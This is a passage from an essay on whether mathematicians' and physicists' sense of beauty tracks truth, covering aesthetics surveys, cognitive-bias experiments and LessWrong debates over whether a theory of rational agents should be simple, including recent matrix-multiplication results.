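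A mistaken expectation survives until somebody finds a proof or counterexample against it, and taste affects where mathematicians look for one. Euler's conjecture lasted 197 years, Mertens's 88, Erdős's 80 and the Jacobian conjecture 87. In those years, mathematicians could believe these conjectures without contradicting anything they had proved.

A proof doesn't show whether mathematicians chose a good concept or question. Bloom thinks the disproof of the unit distance conjecture showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected. He also expects some disappointment, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample didn't supply any. Mathematicians now agree that the conjecture is false, but they can still disagree about how much that matters.

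## Surveys and experiments on the sense of beauty in science and mathematics

Psychologists and philosophers have used questionnaires, brain scans and small experiments to study what scientists and mathematicians find beautiful. Hardly any of these studies test whether beautiful theories are more often true, but the results bear on whether taste could be a sign of truth. If experts disagree about what is beautiful, or like a theory only because they have seen it often, their taste is probably a poor guide to truth.

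### Taste learned from success

McAllister thinks that scientists learn what is beautiful from theories that have worked. He calls this the aesthetic induction in his book on beauty and scientific revolutions. When a theory predicts well, scientists come to like its other features too, such as a kind of symmetry or a description that one can picture. They then favour new theories with the same features, usually without noticing why.

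In his model, a scientific community gives each feature a weight in proportion to the success of the theories that have it. The weight changes slowly because it depends on a whole group of theories. Suppose physicists have tested ten theories based on mechanical models and eight have worked, so that feature has a weight of 0.8. If the next two fail, the weight falls only to 8/12, or 0.67.

Taste should therefore lag behind the evidence. McAllister's example is the nineteenth-century fashion for mechanical models. These had worked well for heat and fluid flow, and in 1884 Lord Kelvin told an audience in Baltimore that the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. But the models of electricity and magnetism, made of imaginary wheels, rods and springs, became more and more intricate. Maxwell and others eventually gave them up and described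 the fields with equations alone.

McAllister believes that a scientific revolution happens when a successful theory clashes so badly with established taste that scientists must break with that taste to accept it. This fits Kepler's ellipses and quantum mechanics, which many experts at first found ugly. General relativity looks like an exception because Einstein admired it at once, but McAllister argues that it suited the taste of its time and so wasn't a revolution in his sense. He may be right, but his account is hard to refute if we can classify theories after seeing how people reacted to them. The Standard Model is a harder case for him, because most physicists still don't find it beautiful after fifty years of success.

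Steven Weinberg, who helped create the Standard Model, took a similar view of trained taste in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He compared the physicist to a horse trainer who looks at a racehorse and calls it beautiful. The trainer has watched many horses win and lose, and partly means that this is the kind of horse that wins. Weinberg thought physicists had learned their taste from nature in much the same way, through many false starts.

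The philosopher Theo Kuipers writes in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?* that Weinberg most admired inevitability. Newton could have chosen a different rule for how gravity weakens with distance, whereas Einstein's theory leaves no such choice. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, interviewed for the same television series, said he found beauty in diversity and in accidents that could never be repeated. We would expect this difference if scientists learn their taste from their own field, because historical accidents explain much in biology and very little in particle physics.

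If taste sums up past success, it contains some information. But a physicist who already knows how well symmetrical theories have done learns nothing more from finding the latest one beautiful. Such taste is also likely to mislead physicists when they most need a new kind of theory. McAllister thinks that if some feature of theories is correlated with success, scientists will eventually discover it, but that the evidence doesn't support Einstein's belief that they already have.

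### Does familiarity explain it?

People often come to like things just because they have come across them before. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and Kuipers cites experiments that found it with music, paintings, Chinese characters and advertisements. Physicists' trained taste may be unreliable for the same reason. They may admire certain theories because they have seen them in every textbook, and they might have admired false theories just as much after equal exposure.

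Kuipers thinks the aesthetic induction is a special form of the mere-exposure effect, in which success strengthens the liking. Scientists grow fond of a feature that keeps turning up in successful theories, and they come to expect that the next theory with that feature will succeed. In his view, their fondness helps them find the truth only to the extent that this expectation is reliable. He knew of no experiments on whether success, or any other reward, strengthens the effect.

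He tried an informal experiment on an audience of 30 in Amsterdam, using the opening sequence of the television series. Of the half who had rarely or never seen it, 40% (about 6 people) found it particularly beautiful, compared with 80% (about 12) of those who had seen it several times. Viewers who disliked the opening may have stopped watching the programme, which would produce the same difference, though most of the regular viewers said they had come to like it more.

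*Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which 20 mathematics students and 20 other students sorted 64 equations into nine piles, from least to most beautiful. Both groups rated the equations they knew as more beautiful. This study has a similar weakness, because students probably understand familiar equations better, and teachers may choose to teach the more attractive ones.

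Familiarity doesn't always lead to liking. Kuipers notes that with repeated exposure, people's liking often rises and then falls as they get bored. *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* (2013) reports a University of Leeds study, co-led by the philosopher Aaron Meskin, in which seeing works of art more often did not necessarily make people like them more. The researchers concluded that the quality of the work still matters. Theories may differ from paintings, but the result makes it less likely that scientists' taste is just habit.

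### Beautiful proofs and simple proofs

Many mathematicians treat beauty and simplicity as nearly the same thing. The mathematician Michael Atiyah said that elegance is "more or less synonymous with simplicity". Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested this idea by surveying 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

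Inglis and Aberdein then looked for groups of adjectives that tended to go together and found four, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" belonged to the aesthetics group, while "simple" marked the low end of intricacy. The table shows how strongly the ratings of some words correlated with those of "beautiful". A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

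| Word | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| difficult | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

A mathematician who thinks a proof is simple is hardly more or less likely to think it beautiful. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that mathematicians connect the two because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind when someone asks for an example of a beautiful proof. That is plausible, but their survey didn't test it.

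"Simple" also has several meanings. A mathematician may call a proof simple because it is short, easy, or hardly worth publishing. Sa and colleagues used a cruder measure of simplicity, the number of characters in an equation. They showed people pairs of equations from a set of 20, asked which was more beautiful, and used the choices to give each equation a score. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered the score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the distance between the best and worst equations. British undergraduates also preferred shorter equations. Chinese mathematicians leaned the same way, but too weakly to rule out chance.

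With only twenty equations, a few very popular short ones could account for much of the result. The two findings are compatible, however, because mathematicians may like equations with few symbols and still not care much whether a beautiful proof is simple.

### Whether mathematicians agree

Inglis and Aberdein couldn't tell from their first survey whether mathematicians share the same taste, because each person had chosen a different proof. In a second study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), they gave 112 mathematicians the same proof. It comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the perfect proofs. The editors call this proof "simply the best".

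The theorem is that if a finite number of points don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, consider every line through at least two of the points, paired with each point not on that line, and choose the pair that is closest together. If the chosen line contained three of the points, two of them would be on the same side of the spot nearest to the chosen point. The line through the chosen point and the farther of those two would then be even closer to the nearer one, which is impossible because we chose the closest pair.

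Participants could give the proof between 4 and 20 points for its aesthetic qualities. About 60% scored it below the midpoint of 12, and 32% above. Neither their research area nor career stage predicted their answers. But the score covered only the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", not "beautiful" or "elegant". Someone could easily think this proof elegant without thinking it profound, so the low scores may exaggerate how many mathematicians were unimpressed. The wide variation in their opinions is harder to explain by the choice of words.

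The same researchers repeated the test with new participants, analysed responses from 194 of them, and again found wide disagreement. This time they told half the participants which book the proof came from. Inglis and Aberdein report in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* that pure mathematicians who knew the source gave the proof an average of 12.7 points, compared with 10.6 from those who didn't. Applied mathematicians gave it about the same score either way, perhaps because fewer of them know of Erdős's joke. This difference between pure and applied mathematicians was only just statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated, but the effect on pure mathematicians was clearer. Their sense of beauty seems to depend partly on what they think respected colleagues admire. This could make taste look more widely shared than it is, since ten people who admire a theory may not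 have judged it independently.

Sa and colleagues found much more agreement. Their participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates, who each judged 20 pairs of equations. The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores had a correlation of 0.85, and both groups put the same equation first, Euler's identity:

1 + e^(iπ) = 0

In a further experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared pairs drawn from a set of eight proofs, and also agreed fairly well. They gave first place to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Sa and colleagues think earlier studies found disagreement because those studies asked for ratings on a fixed scale. Two people can agree that one proof is more beautiful than another but differ about how beautiful a proof must be to deserve a rating of 4.

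That is probably part of the answer, but their method also hides disagreement between individuals. When they divided each group of mathematicians into two halves of 12, the halves' combined scores correlated at about 0.72. Averaging over 12 people removes most individual quirks, so by a standard statistical formula, this implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between any two mathematicians. Some of the difference between individuals will be random, because each made only 20 choices. Mathematicians therefore seem to share a taste as a group, but one mathematician's opinion is a weak guide to another's.

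Physicists usually choose between rival theories, so agreement on which is more beautiful matters more in physics than agreement on scores. But shared taste may have nothing to do with truth. Mathematicians in Britain and China may agree partly because they learn many of the same famous equations, and Euler's identity is famous partly for its beauty. The researchers also did not include any false equations or faulty proofs for comparison.

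### Beauty and the feeling of understanding

Some philosophers suspect that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it helped them to understand something. Semir Zeki and colleagues looked for signs of an experience of beauty separate from understanding in a 2014 study that Sa and colleagues describe. Fifteen postgraduate and postdoctoral mathematicians rated 60 equations for beauty from −5 to 5. Two or three weeks later, they judged them again as ugly, neutral or beautiful while in a brain scanner, then rated how well they understood each one.

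In one study, mathematicians tended to find an equation more beautiful the better they understood it. Beautiful equations also produced more activity in a part of the brain that responds to other kinds of beauty, even after the study controlled for understanding. So mathematicians seem to mean "beautiful" roughly literally when they describe equations. Their judgements weren't very stable, though. The correlation between their earlier and later ratings was 0.61, so the first set predicted less than 40% of the variation in the second.

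More recent work separates understanding from the feeling of understanding. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to rate a proof's beauty and how well they understood it, and also gave them two tests of understanding. Students who said they understood the proof well tended to find it more beautiful, but test scores were almost unrelated to beauty ratings. If experts are similar, the sense that a beautiful theory makes everything clear may be a poor sign of understanding it. Experts may well be better than students at knowing what they understand, so the study should be repeated with them.

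Scientists may value beauty mainly because they enjoy it. Christopher Jacobi, Brandon Vaidyanathan and a colleague surveyed 3,061 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science* (2022). Those who more often experienced beauty, awe and wonder in their work reported greater well-being. We can't tell from the survey whether beauty makes scientists happier or happy scientists notice more of it. Either way, the result gives some support to Morgan's view that beauty can be a good reason to pursue an idea even if it is no reason to believe it.

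### Mistaking beauty for correctness

*The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports two experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether sums were correct. The numbers appeared as patterns of dots, so a sum might show one group of dots plus another, followed by a third group as the answer. In both experiments, participants accepted more of the sums with symmetrical patterns than of those with asymmetrical ones.

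People accepted more sums, both correct and incorrect, when the dots were symmetrical. Symmetry made the sums look right without helping people tell which ones were. If it had worked by making the dots easier to count, people should have accepted more correct sums and rejected more incorrect ones. Because the experimenters knew every answer, they could make the full four-way count that historians of science can't.

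Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) had already proposed a theory that would explain the result, namely that things seem beautiful when our minds can process them easily. If ease also makes a statement seem true, then beautiful statements will tend to seem true whether or not they are. Unlike people making quick judgments about dots, physicists think about a theory for years and have time to check their first impressions. But they have less to check them against when there is no experiment and no proof.

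Simplicity can mislead people in a similar way. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain an imaginary alien's two symptoms, which could have come from one disease or from two diseases at once. The one-disease explanation is simpler in the sense that it has fewer causes. Lombrozo varied how common the diseases were, so that the two-disease explanation was sometimes more likely.

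Suppose, for illustration, that the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, and that each of the other two independently affects 1 in 20. The chance of having both of the other two is then 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, which is 2.5 times the chance of having the single disease. Lombrozo found that people preferred the complicated explanation only when the odds favoured it by much more than should have been needed. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

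Preferring a single cause is often reasonable, since two rare events seldom happen together. But multiplying the two probabilities already accounts for this, so anyone who then gives the single cause extra credit for simplicity counts the same advantage twice. People could overcome the preference when Lombrozo made it completely clear which explanation was more likely. They relied on simplicity mostly when the evidence was harder to interpret, and physicists say they need it in the same situation.

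### When to trust a trained intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were often right, and Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions are missing.

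Weinberg's horse trainer meets these conditions fairly well, because there are races every week and everyone can see which horse won. A physicist judging fundamental theories is in a much worse position. Nature's laws are regular, but it doesn't follow that beauty is a useful clue to them. Feedback is also slow and rare. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters didn't discover it until 2012, and most physicists see only a few fundamental theories decisively tested during their careers. They can also learn from older cases, but mostly through textbooks that leave out the failures.

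Mathematicians get much better practice on small questions. They constantly guess whether a minor statement is true or a method will work, and often find out within days, so their intuition here may be very good. But Erdős's mistaken belief about unit distances went uncorrected for eighty years, so neither he nor most of his successors could learn from it. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can have real skill in some parts of their work and none in others, without knowing where the boundary lies. Being usually right that a calculation has gone wrong may make a physicist too confident about which fundamental theory is true.

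## Whether a theory of rational agents should be expected to be simple

Agent theorists have even less chance than physicists to learn from their mistakes, because they study idealised systems and seldom see a definition fail. Many still expect the right theory to be simple, and some have argued for this on grounds other than taste. They made most of these arguments in essays and comment threads on LessWrong, where critics answered them at length. To judge the arguments, we need to know what is supposed to be simple.

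Even if the ideal standard for rational agents is simple, real agents may not be simple to describe or build. In chess, the complete ideal standard fits in one sentence: a perfect player always chooses a move that leads to the best result it can force against the best replies. No one can follow this standard, because there are far too many continuations to check. A description of how a real grandmaster chooses moves would be enormously longer. A design for building a strong player can be fairly short, such as letting a neural network play millions of games against itself and adjusting it as it wins and loses. But the finished network contains millions of numbers, which nobody can read as a theory of chess.

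### Laws and tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, asked in *Beautiful Probability* (2008) whether we should expect rationality to be simple on some level. His main example comes from Jaynes. Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decides beforehand to treat exactly 100 patients. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and decides to continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients, with 70 cures each.

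Under the usual statistical procedure, a researcher calculates how often a treatment with a cure rate of 60% would do at least this well by luck. For the first researcher, that means 70 or more cures in 100 patients, which has a probability of about 2.5%. The second researcher could have stopped at many other points, each of which was another opportunity for a lucky result, so his figure is higher. The first trial may therefore count as statistically significant and the second not, although the patients fared identically.

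A Bayesian, who uses Bayes' rule for all reasoning under uncertainty, asks instead how much more probable these results are under one cure rate than under another. For 70% against 60%, the answer is

(0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

The stopping plans don't appear in this formula. Once we know the results, a researcher's decision to stop gives us no further information about the true cure rate. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that the strength of evidence should depend on a researcher's private thoughts.

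In his essay, the statisticians on the other side (usually called frequentists) say only that different tools suit different jobs. A better reply is that the stopping plan changes how often a method misleads people. Suppose a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a researcher uses it once, at the end of a trial. A researcher who applies it ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first positive result, will get a false alarm about 19% of the time. With unlimited patients and checks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

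Bayesians can answer that the ratio of 8.7 is harder to produce by choosing when to stop. If the true cure rate is 60%, a researcher who keeps adding patients until the ratio in favour of 70% is that high will succeed at most one time in 8.7, even with unlimited patients. Yudkowsky seems right about how much these 100 patients should change our minds. But a regulator who sets rules for thousands of trials, Bayesian or not, also needs to know how often each rule will approve a useless drug, which depends on the stopping plan.

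Yudkowsky's wider argument rests on proofs that consistent reasoning must follow the rules of probability. Cox's theorem shows that any numerical measure of belief that meets certain conditions is equivalent to probability. People who break the rules can also accept sets of bets that are sure to lose money overall. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather.

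Dirac thought a beautiful theory was probably true, but Yudkowsky concludes that the Bayesian rules are laws and that "the beauty is a side effect". His argument therefore doesn't depend on beauty having a good track record. It does depend on the proofs covering enough of what we mean by rationality, and they leave a lot open. Cox assumed that a single number can express a belief, which people who prefer ranges of probability deny. The rules also don't determine anyone's starting probabilities, so two people can follow them perfectly and still disagree about almost everything.

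Yudkowsky admits that we often can't do the Bayesian calculation, and he compares it to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine that no one could use to power a car. An engine that takes heat from a hot source and releases some of it to a cold one can turn at most this share of the heat into work:

1 − T_cold / T_hot

A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can be at most 50% efficient. This limit holds however messy the engine's design, and engineers can use it to see how much room for improvement they have.

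Comparing the Bayesian ideal to the Carnot limit is a good answer to people who think that an ideal is irrelevant if no one can reach it. But we usually can't measure how far a real reasoner falls short of the Bayesian ideal, because it depends on the starting probabilities and nobody can calculate it for hard problems. An engineer, by contrast, can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures and measure how far a real engine falls short of it.

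This also makes it difficult to test Yudkowsky's claim that any practical method works to the extent that it approximates the ideal. He points out that linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, gives the best single Bayesian estimate if errors follow a bell curve and all lines were equally likely beforehand. A common refinement, which discourages steep slopes, corresponds to a bell-curve prior for the slopes. These correspondences are exact, but once we know a method succeeds, we can often find a prior that makes it look Bayesian, and finding one tells us little about why the method succeeded.

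Yudkowsky's last example is the sequence of cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125. The differences between neighbours are 7, 19, 37 and 61, which look irregular, but if we take differences twice more, every number is 6. He thinks critics who call rationality messy are like someone who stops at the first differences. He may be right, but he chose a sequence he knew had a simple rule. With a list of telephone numbers, we could keep taking differences and never reach a constant. The example shows that something can look messy and still follow a simple rule, but it doesn't show that rationality does.

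The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes a more practical objection in *Against strong bayesianism*. In a dialogue there, one speaker tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian and asks whether to consider only hypotheses that describe the entire universe, and whether to calculate probabilities to as many digits as possible. The other keeps answering that this is too hard or not worth the effort, and recommends common sense. If we need common sense to decide when to follow the ideal, much of what makes people rational lies outside it. A reader who disagreed replied that some useful ideas in game theory, such as costly signalling, are hard to state precisely without a formal model of beliefs and preferences. Both can be right, since a theory may help us define concepts without giving much advice.

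Even if Yudkowsky is right about the standard, real minds could be very different. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* points out that many philosophers use Bayesianism as a standard, while cognitive scientists use it to model how people actually think. The scientists need experiments on people to support their models, and no theorem about consistency can replace those experiments.

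### Momentum or evolutionary fitness

Ngo wrote the best-known statement of the opposing view ten years after Yudkowsky's essay. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no one can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Rationality realists, as Ngo described them, think intelligence is like momentum and expect a simple and powerful theory of it. He thought it was probably more like fitness, mainly because intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural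 networks.

Ngo didn't consider AIXI a simple theory of intelligence, despite its short definition. He thought calling it one was like calling physics a simple theory of biology.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replied that fitness is a bad example, because biologists have a good mathematical theory of evolution. Suppose that one strain of bacteria leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the other bacteria around it and starts as 1% of the population. After n generations, the ratio of that strain to the rest is

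(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

and it makes up half of the population after about 48 generations. This simple equation holds for any organism that reproduces by copying itself. But someone has to put in the 10%, and to work that out from the bacteria's genes and environment would take a great deal of biology. So Kosoy is right that a simple theory can describe how fitness works in general, and Ngo is right that it doesn't give the fitness of any particular organism.

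Kosoy also gave a positive argument for simplicity. We expect a fairly simple theory of what shapes continents can have, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because a theory of one arbitrary continent has to contain the information that picks it out from all the others in the universe. A human brain is also a particular case, with all the accidents of its evolution, but rationality in general is not. Kosoy considers rationality even more fundamental than physics, because we need it to discover physics, so by Occam's razor its theory should be simple.

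This argument explains well why messy brains are compatible with a simple general theory, but it doesn't show that such a theory exists. If a theory has to be at least as complicated as the description of its subject, a subject with a short description can have a simple theory or a very complicated one. The whole numbers take only a few lines to define, yet the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about them, ran to more than 100 pages. A general theory may also be simple because it predicts hardly anything. "Any list of 128 yes/no answers" is a short description that covers every such list but doesn't help predict the next answer.

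Even if rationality is fundamental, it is doubtful that a theory of it must therefore be simple. Ngo replied that we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, but mathematics is far more complicated than the game. Another reader suggested that physics and rationality are fundamental in different ways, since we need rationality to learn physics, while reasoners are made of matter that obeys physics. Neither fact implies that rationality has a simple core.

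Kosoy limits the claim of simplicity to abstract theories of rational agents. Such a theory can still account for agents' limited computing power, for example by requiring that an agent's running time grow no faster than some power of the size of its problem. A requirement of exactly 245n³ steps for a problem of size n is tied to a particular kind of computer, and theories at that level will be messier. Kosoy pictures a tower with the abstract theory at the bottom and floors above it for particular hardware, goals and environments. On this view, almost any real AI system belongs on the upper floors.

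A foundational theory of rational agents could be simple without being useful to engineers, and safety researchers disagree about whether it would be useful. Kosoy thinks it is essential for AI safety, because the main danger is that a powerful system will pursue a slightly wrong measure of what people want, and this could happen on any hardware. Rohin Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be precise enough to support many layers of engineering built on top of it. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits, and build a search engine on many layers of such parts, only because each layer almost never fails. If each of ten layers held 95% of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would hold together only about 60% of the time.

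Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, said that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it, just as biologists want a theory of evolution. He also replied to Shah that a good safety argument needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely, not an exact model of everything. So people can have good reasons to work on agent foundations even if they expect the resulting theory to be untidy.

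### The matrix multiplication objection

Another commenter replied to Kosoy, arguing that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The commenter's example was multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each, which takes n³ multiplications by the method taught in school. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger tables can be split into four blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks, so the saving repeats and the exponent drops from 3 to about 2.81. For tables with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million).

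Later researchers lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*), but their methods became more and more complicated. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a further improvement, using an optimisation procedure that an AI coding agent helped design. The commenter thought that human intelligence might similarly be a long list of tricks for exploiting particular regularities in our surroundings, with no simple core.

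Kosoy saw two possibilities for matrix multiplication. The first is that there is a best exponent, with a method that achieves it, which mathematicians can understand, and a proof that nothing does better. Most experts expected this exponent to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that it can't be lower, because writing down the answer takes about n² steps. The second possibility is that the methods get more complicated without limit as they approach the best exponent, and finding them becomes impossibly hard. Kosoy expected that mathematicians could prove this too, and understand the proof. Either way, they would have an intelligible theory of matrix multiplication, even if the best methods were messy.

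The exponent of matrix multiplication for complex numbers is probably 9/4, or 2.25. An internal OpenAI model lowered the upper bound to that value in early October 2026. By the end of the month, the computer scientist Shpilka (2026) had written up the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released what it says is a proof that no lower exponent is possible. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the proof is 111 pages long and that computers have checked part of it.

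If the proof holds, the result fits Kosoy's first possibility fairly well. There is a definite limit, people can explain a method that reaches it, and the number is tidy. The commenter's trend would then have been a poor guide, since the increasingly elaborate improvements were approaching a limit that nobody expected. The experts who expected 2 would also have been wrong. The new method is surely still harder to state than the one taught in school, so the simplest version of the objection still stands.

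Kosoy also assumed that mathematicians would be able to understand the proof, whichever possibility was true. This assumption can fail, at least for a while. The first proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, for example, was far too long for anyone to read. A limit on what agents can do might likewise be easy to state but have no proof that people can follow.

A theory about algorithms is different from a good algorithm. A commenter pointed out that a simple procedure can produce complicated solutions, as when programmers train a neural network. Ngo replied that programmers can run this procedure without understanding the network it produces. So even if engineers find a simple recipe for building intelligent agents, we may still have no simple description of the agents. Kosoy thinks we lack this understanding partly because the study of neural networks is young, and notes that people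 built engines before they had thermodynamics. The commenter thought some complicated things may be too hard to prove anything about.

### Ngo's change of mind

In the 2018 discussion, a reader called Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that the planets must move in circles because circles are simple, and the other saying that nature is too complicated for any rule. Villiam thought the first group's successors would find the truth, even though the group was wrong about circles, because the second group had no reason to keep looking. Kepler's later finding that the planets move in ellipses fits this account.

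Ngo replied that astronomy was a special case. Sociologists who want to know what makes people happy, or investors who want to know which companies will succeed, can make progress by trying things and watching what happens. If they began with elegant equations, they might spend a long time on unjustified simplifications. He thought rationality realists drew their analogies from physics when they should have considered other fields too.

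In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay on agent foundations, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically". He now accepts something very close to rationality realism and thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that they apply to agents of every size, and that evidence from economics and politics can therefore help AI researchers.

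The best-known sceptic's change of mind is some evidence that a simple theory exists, since he knew the objections as well as anyone. But it is weak evidence, because he is only one expert and gives no new argument in his comment. If agency is scale-free, agent theorists could also test their theories on companies and governments, without waiting for more powerful AI.

### Research without experiments

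Altair argues in his essay that researchers already have the facts they need about agents, after decades of living among them, and lack only understanding. He says that being asked about experiments feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. In his view, the answers follow from what we already know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He thinks chemistry is different because everyday experience is consistent with too many theories of matter.

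Altair thinks the theory of computation developed in this way. Archimedes couldn't have worked it out, because he had no experience of computing machines, but people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have. Altair also wrote that Alan Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one of them, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he wasn't very confident and welcomed the correction.

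The correction makes Turing a less useful precedent. Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, and Turing needed a definition of "mechanical procedure" good enough to show that the answer was no. His definition also agreed with a very different one that Alonzo Church had proposed, which was strong evidence that both men had found the right concept, even without an experiment. Agent theorists have no comparable question with a definite answer to test their definitions against, though they could look for similar agreement between different definitions.

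The long anonymous reply under the essay criticizes the choice of precedent. Its author grants that a compact, elegant set of rules describes the world remarkably well, but points out that infinitely many other such sets do not. A theory can resemble the true one without being even approximately right. Computation may also be a rare case of an intuitive idea that people managed to define neatly. If Altair compares agency with computation because both seem to need a neat definition, he is assuming what he has to show. The author adds that people learned from experience where the theory of computation is useful. A proof that an algorithm is fast in principle doesn't help if the algorithm would take too long on any real computer.

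Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, thought that agency might resemble either computation or the complex systems that biologists study. For example, an animal's use of energy grows roughly as the ¾ power of its weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists noticed this pattern, called Kleiber's law, in measurements before Geoffrey West and others derived it from the way that blood vessels and similar networks branch. If agency is like this, theorists who avoid data may never notice the facts that most need explaining. Bagiński leaves open which comparison is better, and that seems right.

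A reader called aysja defended theory by listing important ideas that came largely from thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of velocity at an instant, Boole's logic, information theory, Turing machines and Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Another was Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure that doesn't simply repeat. The anonymous critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists later compared them with experiments, corrected the flawed ones and discarded others.

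The list shows that careful thought can produce major discoveries, but it contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how often that happens. Several of the thinkers also started from good data. Einstein relied on a well-tested theory of electricity and magnetism, and Schrödinger on experiments in which X-rays had caused mutations. Boole and Turing are closer to Altair's case because they mainly supplied definitions, which people could judge by what they could prove and build with them.

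Nate Showell, another critic, compared agent foundations with string theory, which proposes that all forces and particles arise from tiny vibrating strings. Following Hossenfelder's criticism of string theorists, he argued that both groups have chosen a subject that nobody can test. String theorists study energies far beyond the reach of any collider, and agent theorists study idealised superintelligent systems. He thinks both use observations mainly as targets to fit their theories to. He also thinks agent foundations compares poorly with early computer science, whose founders could expect to run experiments one day.

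Altair replied that this misdescribes his work. He wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and he says most researchers in the field don't reason mainly about idealised superintelligences. Showell asked to see the predictions. A third participant, Cole Wyeth, offered one about how language models would predict certain sequences, and said it seemed to have come true.

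Altair's aim makes the comparison with string theory less damaging, because near-future AI systems are much easier to study than the energies at which strings would show up. It also makes experiments harder to dismiss. He explained that he only meant he couldn't see how experiments would help with his current work, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After more than three years he still had no theory definite enough to check, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

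## How elegant theories of rational agents have fared when checked

Some theories of rational agents are much more developed than Altair's. Expected utility theory, AIXI and infra-Bayesian physicalism are all elegant, and precise enough to check. Checks have found a serious problem in each. Psychologists compared expected utility theory with people's choices, mathematicians proved theorems about AIXI, and the inventors of infra-Bayesian physicalism compared it with their own sense of what is worth wanting.

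### Expected utility and Allais's gambles

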